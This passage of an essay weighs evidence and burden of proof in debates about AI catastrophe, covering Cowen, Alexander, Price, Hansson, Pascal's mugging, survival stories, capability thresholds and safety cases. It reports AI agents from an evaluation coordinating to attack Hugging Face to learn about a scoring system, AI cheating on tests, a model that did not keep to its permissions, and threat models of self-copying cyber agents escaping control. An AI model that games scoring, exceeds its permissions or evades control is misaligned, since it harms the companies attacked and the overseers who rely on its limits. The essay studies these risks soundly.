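None of these warnings mentioned hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board, or an attack on another company to learn about a scoring system. Vinge's prisoner talked his way out, and Sable's copies found one another but were trying to get free. Like the pre-2001 warnings of suicide hijackings, these warnings were right about the kind of event but gave little detail.

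A prediction deserves more credit the more surprising the event would otherwise have been. By 2025, after many reports of AI systems cheating on tests, it took little foresight to predict more cheating. The 2016 warning was more impressive because there was much less evidence at the time.

We also have to count the warnings that failed. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about companies, AI firms automate most of their own research in 2025. That didn't happen, although they offered the story as an illustration, not a forecast. If Barnett and colleagues are right, Yudkowsky and Soares also failed to expect chatbots as well behaved as today's. We should also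 count the reassurances that failed, such as the assumption that the agents in OpenAI's evaluation couldn't reach one another. Without a full list of both, we can't say whether the pessimists have been better forecasters or have only made more predictions.

### What one incident cannot show

The attack should raise our estimate of the danger somewhat. Suppose the chance of seeing an incident like this by now was 90 per cent if AI could cause a catastrophe and 50 per cent if it couldn't. A starting probability of 10 per cent that it could then rises to about 17 per cent. Someone who thinks such incidents were bound to happen either way should hardly change their estimate, while someone who was sure that agents would never cooperate against instructions should change it a lot.

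The incident barely helps us decide whether Yudkowsky and Soares or their critics are right. An AI with alien aims might attack a company to improve its score, but so might an AI that cheats in exams as people do. We also learn almost nothing from the incident about AIs far more capable than people, because people were able to discover the attack, investigate it and publish what they found.

An intrusion into one company is also a long way from a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the chance of a permanent disaster into two parts:

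P(permanent disaster) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery | catastrophe) + P(permanent disaster without a catastrophe).

The last term covers cases such as a gradual and irreversible loss of control. If a catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening, survivors had a 10 per cent chance of failing to recover from it, and the last term was 1 per cent, the total would be 2 per cent. The attack on Hugging Face gives us some information about the chance that agents will act outside their limits, which may affect the first factor, but none about whether people could recover from a catastrophe.

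The most useful evidence may be how long companies take to trace an attack. Hugging Face disclosed this one on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. If companies trace the next such attack within an hour, Barnett and colleagues will have a good example of learning by correction. If it takes them a month because the agents have become better at hiding their activity, the case for expecting only one try will look stronger.

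## What each kind of response requires

People have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows whether it could cause a catastrophe. They often start by arguing about who has to supply the details. Doubters say believers should explain how a catastrophe would happen, and some believers answer that doubters should explain how we would avoid one.

### "We can't predict it"

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can supply the details, because people can't foresee the long-run effects of a radical new technology. When printing began, he says, nobody had any real idea what it would change. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, including those in which AI kills us all. He also thinks that people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier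 to describe how things break down than how they keep working.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, we would have no idea what it would do, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander looks for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind, but finds problems with three candidates. The first starts from how often major inventions have killed everybody, which is never. But we could also start from how often a more intelligent human species has wiped out its predecessor, which Alexander says is every time, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer the first record. The second argument is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, and so has a 1 per cent chance. By that reasoning,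 we could make the starship safer just by thinking of more things the aliens might want. The third argument puts the chance of a danger at zero until somebody proves the danger is real. In response, Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is open to the objection he makes to counting futures, which is that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. He says we should give a probability of 50 per cent to a statement we know nothing about. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will do neither" can't all have a 50 per cent chance. He doesn't need the rule, because he says his estimate of 33 per cent comes from thinking about the question at length.

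Alexander is right about the fallacy, but Cowen doesn't quite commit it. Cowen expects large upheavals, supports work on making AI safe and has paid for some of it. He argues that the calm of recent decades will end whatever we do, so the future is uncertain either way and we may as well go ahead and get the benefits of AI. He adds that if Americans wait, China may take the lead.

This argument itself relies on predictions. Cowen expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. If nobody can foresee where a radical technology leads, he shouldn't be confident about at least the first prediction. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* also points out that Cowen had called recent progress in AI unpredictable, although some people who now worry about controlling AI had predicted it correctly.

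One reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* noted that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. So Cowen's agnosticism is a fair objection to anyone who is certain of doom, and equally to anyone who puts the risk at one in a billion.

### Who has to prove what

The investor Marc Andreessen puts the whole burden of proof on those who believe AI will destroy humanity. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning, this claim is extraordinary and therefore requires extraordinary proof. He also finds the claim contradictory because it describes an AI capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule sends it astray. That is less contradictory than it sounds. The chess engine Stockfish plays far better than any human, yet it fails to recognize some obvious draws.

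In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price puts most of the burden on the doubters. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments test many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

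Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, warned the day before the launch that cold weather could make the seals fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, the launch went ahead, and the seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed estimated it at about one in 100.

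Andreessen and Price can both be right, because Andreessen's rule is about what to believe and Price's is about what to do. A walker who finds a mushroom may think it is probably edible and still refuse to eat it. People who overlook this difference may conclude that we needn't act against something because nobody has proved that it is dangerous. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this the "proof-seeking fallacy" in *Fallacies of risk* (2004).

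But Price's rule is little help in deciding how much we should do. The walker gives up only a mushroom, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might lose new medicines and much else. Price suggests that the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, might be a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out our species. That may be a sensible goal for engineers, but we can't use it to decide when to stop without knowing what we would lose by stopping. It is also unclear what the equivalent of one flight would be for AI.

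### Asking how we survive

Three philosophers have turned the doubters' demand around. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If we survive, one of the premises must be false. The paper then describes four ways this could happen:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
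- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy us.
- Some of them do have such a reason, but we reliably detect them and switch them off.

Cappelen and his co-authors think doubters should have to say which of these they expect, and raise problems for each. A ban, for example, would need the whole world to agree, even though each country and company would gain by carrying on.

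"AI Survival Stories" treats the four stories as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25 per cent. That chance falls to one in 10,000 if each layer has a 90 per cent chance of working, and rises to about 66 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance.

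A doubter can object to survival stories as others object to stories of doom. He may not be able to say which layer will save us, but he can reply that he expects one of them to, just as a believer expects an AI to find some way to win.

The list may also be incomplete. The paper assumes that humanity is destroyed if all four stories fail, so omitting a way of surviving raises its estimate of doom. Adding a fifth story with a 50 per cent chance of working would halve an estimate of 6.25 per cent to about 3.1 per cent. RAND's starting hypothesis, that people are too adaptable and spread out for an AI to kill them all, has no obvious place among the four stories. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately don't discuss how an AI would destroy us, so they can't say how much human resilience would help. They mention that we could add other survival stories, but they don't calculate how these would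 change the estimate.

The estimated risk also depends on how many layers we count. We could combine the four stories into two, one in which AI never becomes extremely powerful and one in which it does but we survive. If each had a 50 per cent chance, the risk would be 25 per cent. With ten layers at 50 per cent each, it would be about 0.1 per cent. So giving every layer an even chance isn't neutral, and neither is giving every possible future the same chance.

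The paper has a better argument that avoids this problem. If you think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI ever becomes extremely powerful, you have to be more than 75 per cent confident that we would survive it to keep the total risk below 5 per cent. But the argument covers the next few thousand years, and its definition of destruction includes a drastic fall in population or humans losing the ability to make meaningful choices. Someone thinking about literal extinction in the next thirty years could accept the conclusion and still think the danger is small.

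Turning the question around and asking doubters how we would survive shows them which assumptions they rely on. Someone who says that AI won't destroy us because we would switch it off, for example, has made a claim about off switches that other people can check. The reversed question doesn't add any evidence, though, since each survival story just denies a step in an argument for doom.

### Fearing anything powerful and unknown

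Doubters also object that if we take a risk with no known mechanism seriously, we could fear almost anything on the same grounds. Hansson's *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) examines such reasoning in debates about nanotechnology. He calls it a "mere possibility argument": A can lead to B, B would be bad, so we shouldn't do A.

Such an argument is sometimes good enough. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and, as a joke, puts it to his head. We have no reason to think it is loaded, but he should still listen to somebody who says that it could be, because he gives up nothing by putting it down. Hansson contrasts this with a demand to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to the right organ, because they might turn out to be poisonous after years of use. They might, but they might also cure people whom existing drugs can't.

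We can also produce as many mere possibility arguments as we like. Almost anything we do might start a quarrel that ends in war, but so might doing nothing. Hansson therefore proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we ask whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. In the test of alternative causes, we ask whether something just as bad is equally plausible if we don't take the action. He applies the second test to the complaint that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Any useful new technology might do that, so the complaint gives us no special reason to avoid nanotechnology.

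The bare claim that AI could kill everybody does badly on the first test, because AI could also save everybody, for instance by helping us stop a pandemic. Cowen makes a similar point. The bare claim that something powerful and poorly understood could be dangerous does badly on the second test, because people could have said it about electricity.

The capability-gap argument does better on the second test if its premises have some support, because AI might be able to pursue goals and find new ways around obstacles, including us, and electricity can't. To pass the first test, its supporters have to show that an AI that outmatched us would more plausibly harm us than protect us. They can try to do that with evidence about what aims training produces and whether people can correct those aims. Without such evidence, "it would be much more capable than us" is a mere possibility argument.

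Hansson also mentions some signs that a possibility deserves a closer look, including novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems in balance. Advanced AI seems to have all three, since it is new, anyone can copy it across the world, and companies are building it into the economy. But an engineered organism could have them too, so these signs are more useful for deciding what to investigate than what to ban.

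Some people will reasonably stay cautious even with evidence. One commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that many machine-learning researchers are "conservative" about drawing strong conclusions from abstract arguments without directly relevant data. Such caution is a good reason to give a long argument less weight, but not to ignore it.

### Pascal's mugging

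If the stakes are large enough, it can seem that we must act on even a tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky coined the name, and Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) made it famous. In the version that Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) retells, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 10^18 days of happy life in return. If the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, then on a simple calculation he should hand it over unless the chance that the stranger can deliver is below one in 10^18. If the chance is lower than that, the stranger can always promise more days.

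Arguments about extinction can take the same form. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10^52 human lives. He concludes that, even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub argues that a stranger should buy him a pint, citing plausible facts about the distant future and the minute chance that everyday acts could affect it.

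Price answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that worried experts give are "very far from tiny". The mathematician Olle Häggström also defends the argument that AI is an existential risk. He counts any nonzero probability that something will go wrong as a risk, which would make almost everything a risk. But in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he stresses that he isn't making an argument like Pascal's wager.

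A donor might object that her contribution has only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is fairly likely. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares this to voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, but we don't usually call voting a Pascal's mugging. The comparison works if the election is close and enough small contributions together can change the result. It wouldn't justify campaigning for a candidate who has no chance of winning.

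One way to spot a Pascal's mugging is to count only the people alive today. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which justifies a great deal of effort at prevention even if we ignore the distant future. A one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight expected deaths, which might justify a modest safety measure, such as a new set of traffic lights. Anyone who still wants the world to stop building AI at those odds is relying almost entirely on the value of 10^52 possible future people.

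### How detail changes the sums

We can now ask how much we need to know before taking different kinds of action. Let p be the chance of a harm, H the size of the harm, r the share of the risk that a measure would remove, and C what the measure costs, including any benefits we give up. On a simple reckoning, the measure is worth taking if p × r × H is greater than C, or in other words if

p > C / (r × H).

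The table applies this to a harm of 1,000,000 units. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Defence aimed at the right route | 100 | 50% | 0.02% |
| The same defence, aimed at a guess | 100 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Stopping altogether | 100,000 | 90% | 11% |

Knowing the route makes the defence a hundred times more effective, so we can justify it even if the catastrophe is a hundred times less likely. We don't need to know the route to stop AI development, but stopping is so expensive that we need much better evidence that there is a danger at all. A scenario could provide some of that evidence, and so could a good argument for the premises about AI's abilities and aims.

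### Attention and research

People need very little detail to justify paying attention or doing research. Cowen rejects every specific scenario as unlikely but has still paid for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to have the aims we want. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) considers the danger that physicists will find a theory beneath quantum theory that greatly speeds up computing and machine learning. It argues that research on this danger would be worthwhile even if the chance were a thousand times smaller than its author thinks. But it adds that this conclusion might not hold if we have to discount tiny probabilities heavily to avoid Pascal's mugging.

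Responding to a risk also takes attention. Price criticises an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI was already doing harm. He replies that we can care about both, and that the same regulators will have to deal with both. That is true, but their time is limited, and a vague danger may deserve some of it without deserving as much as a fraud that is already taking people's money.

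Researchers also have to choose what to study. Even a rough threat model helps them do this, whereas a general fear of AI doesn't suggest a first experiment. Somebody who fears that AI systems will hide their intentions might study how to detect lies, while somebody who fears a gradual loss of control over the economy might study how companies hand over decisions to AI.

### Defences against a particular harm

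In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argue for describing AI catastrophes in detail. They complain that most accounts of losing control of AI show only that a catastrophe is conceivable and offer no "action-relevant guidance". They think such accounts even encourage delay, because governments may decide to wait for clearer signs if the danger depends on a distant superintelligence and a long chain of uncertain steps.

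Dubber and Lazar's threat model concerns AI systems that armed forces might build to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. They argue that countries have strong reasons to aim such systems at essential services and to deploy them before testing them fully. If people lost control of one, it could copy itself to many other machines, whereas a single rogue robot would soon run out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar therefore worry less about the robot. In this way, we can also use a threat model to decide where not to spend money.

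In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous system of this kind, and they thought such a system would be weakest at deciding for itself what to do. The attack on Hugging Face a year later suggests that AI agents have become better at this, although the agents in that attack came from a company's evaluation rather than an army.

The defences follow from the threat model. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate parts, so that an intruder in a water system can't get into the power grid. They want operators to keep paper copies of critical records and to be able to run essential services by hand. They also suggest tools to detect software copying itself in unusual ways, and decoys that lure copies into isolated machines, where defenders can study them.

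Only some of these measures depend on this particular threat model. Decoys for AI systems make little sense unless we expect AI systems to spread. But manual controls and paper records would also help after a flood, a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack, and Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that experts have long recommended many such measures. For these, the threat model is mainly a reason to stop putting the work off.

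Believers have written few threat models, which may seem odd if such models are so useful. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested some reasons when asked about this online. Any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, and a reader with the right background will probably notice an obvious mistake. This is demoralising for the writer, especially if others treat the mistake as a refutation of the whole view. Writing a story is also hard and slow, and it isn't clear what anybody would do with the result. Finally, many of the people most interested in the future expect AI to improve so suddenly that there isn't much to describe.

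These reasons are plausible, so a shortage of published stories is weak evidence that there is no danger. But they apply better to full scenarios than to threat models, and Christiano said he was less sure how much work there was on threat models. The story of a particular attack fails if one step is wrong, but Dubber and Lazar's advice to separate the water system from the power grid would still be good if they were wrong about which country would build the first such weapon.

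### Stopping, delaying and containing

Some measures work against many routes to catastrophe at once. An engineer who makes a bridge several times stronger than it should need to be doesn't have to predict which lorry will be overloaded. A laboratory can keep a dangerous sample behind two sets of doors without knowing which member of staff will forget to close one. Similarly, a company that doesn't build a dangerous AI avoids any harm that AI might have caused.

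Containment requires knowing more about the danger than stopping does, because we have to know the possible ways out. Two sets of laboratory doors won't contain a sample that can escape through the drains. To build in a margin of safety, we also need some idea of the load. We can build a bridge to carry three times the weight of the heaviest lorry we expect, but nobody knows how to measure whether a safeguard is three times as strong as it needs to be to contain an AI.

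The burden of stopping depends heavily on how long the stop lasts. A company can order a few weeks' delay because a test looked wrong. The ban that Cappelen and colleagues describe would have to last for thousands of years, and they consider versions that would outlaw all machine learning, or even programming languages. It would be unreasonable to accept such a ban because of a mere possibility of catastrophe.

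A ban also has to work. Dubber and Lazar doubt that countries could prohibit military AI cyber agents, because such weapons are cheap, easy to hide and easy to copy. They fear that a ban would make defenders complacent while rogue states and criminals carried on. In the formula, such a ban would lower r as well as raise C. Supporters of a ban therefore need to explain in detail how to enforce it, even if they don't need to explain how AI would kill us.

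They may also need details to persuade people. In a 2024 interview, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that governments can force industries to comply in an emergency, but that with AI they had so far seen only a line on a graph. Cappelen and colleagues, who quote the interview, think an accident might change this, so long as AI clearly caused it and nobody could blame a minor fault that was easy to fix. They suggest that safety researchers should prepare to use accidents to win support for a ban, because preventing every small accident might leave people unconvinced until a much larger one. We should be wary of this idea, because the small accidents would certainly hurt somebody and the ban might never come. But politicians often act only after a disaster, and a detailed scenario is a much less harmful way to get their attention.

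### What developers did in 2026

The leading AI companies rely partly on capability thresholds, which specify what an AI would have to be able to do before the company adds stronger safeguards. A threshold covers a class of harm without describing how the harm would come about, so it is closer to a threat model than to a scenario. For example, OpenAI has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2).

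In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It treated this uncertainty as a reason to act, though it hadn't shown that Astra was dangerous. In September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, released a version that refuses advanced requests about hacking, and limited the full version to a small group of testers. Anthropic had reached the opposite verdict on its model Mythos 5 in June, judging that the model hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold, though it said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

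Like fault trees, thresholds cover only what somebody has thought of, so a model could stay below all of them and still be dangerous.

A partial answer to this is the safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. If they were required, the developer would have to explain why a catastrophe won't happen, so critics wouldn't have to describe one to be heard. The developer would still have to think of the ways its system could fail, and might miss some. But it knows the system better than anyone else, and if its argument had an obvious gap, the delay would fall on the developer rather than on its critics.

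Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it hadn't reliably kept to what it had permission to do. Nobody had to explain what harm the model would have caused, just as a bank needn't work out what a new cashier would have stolen before refusing him the keys. The decision was fairly easy for OpenAI because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and would bear most of the loss itself. A government that wanted every company to hold back its best models for ten years would be asking other people to give up much more, and should expect them to want much more evidence.
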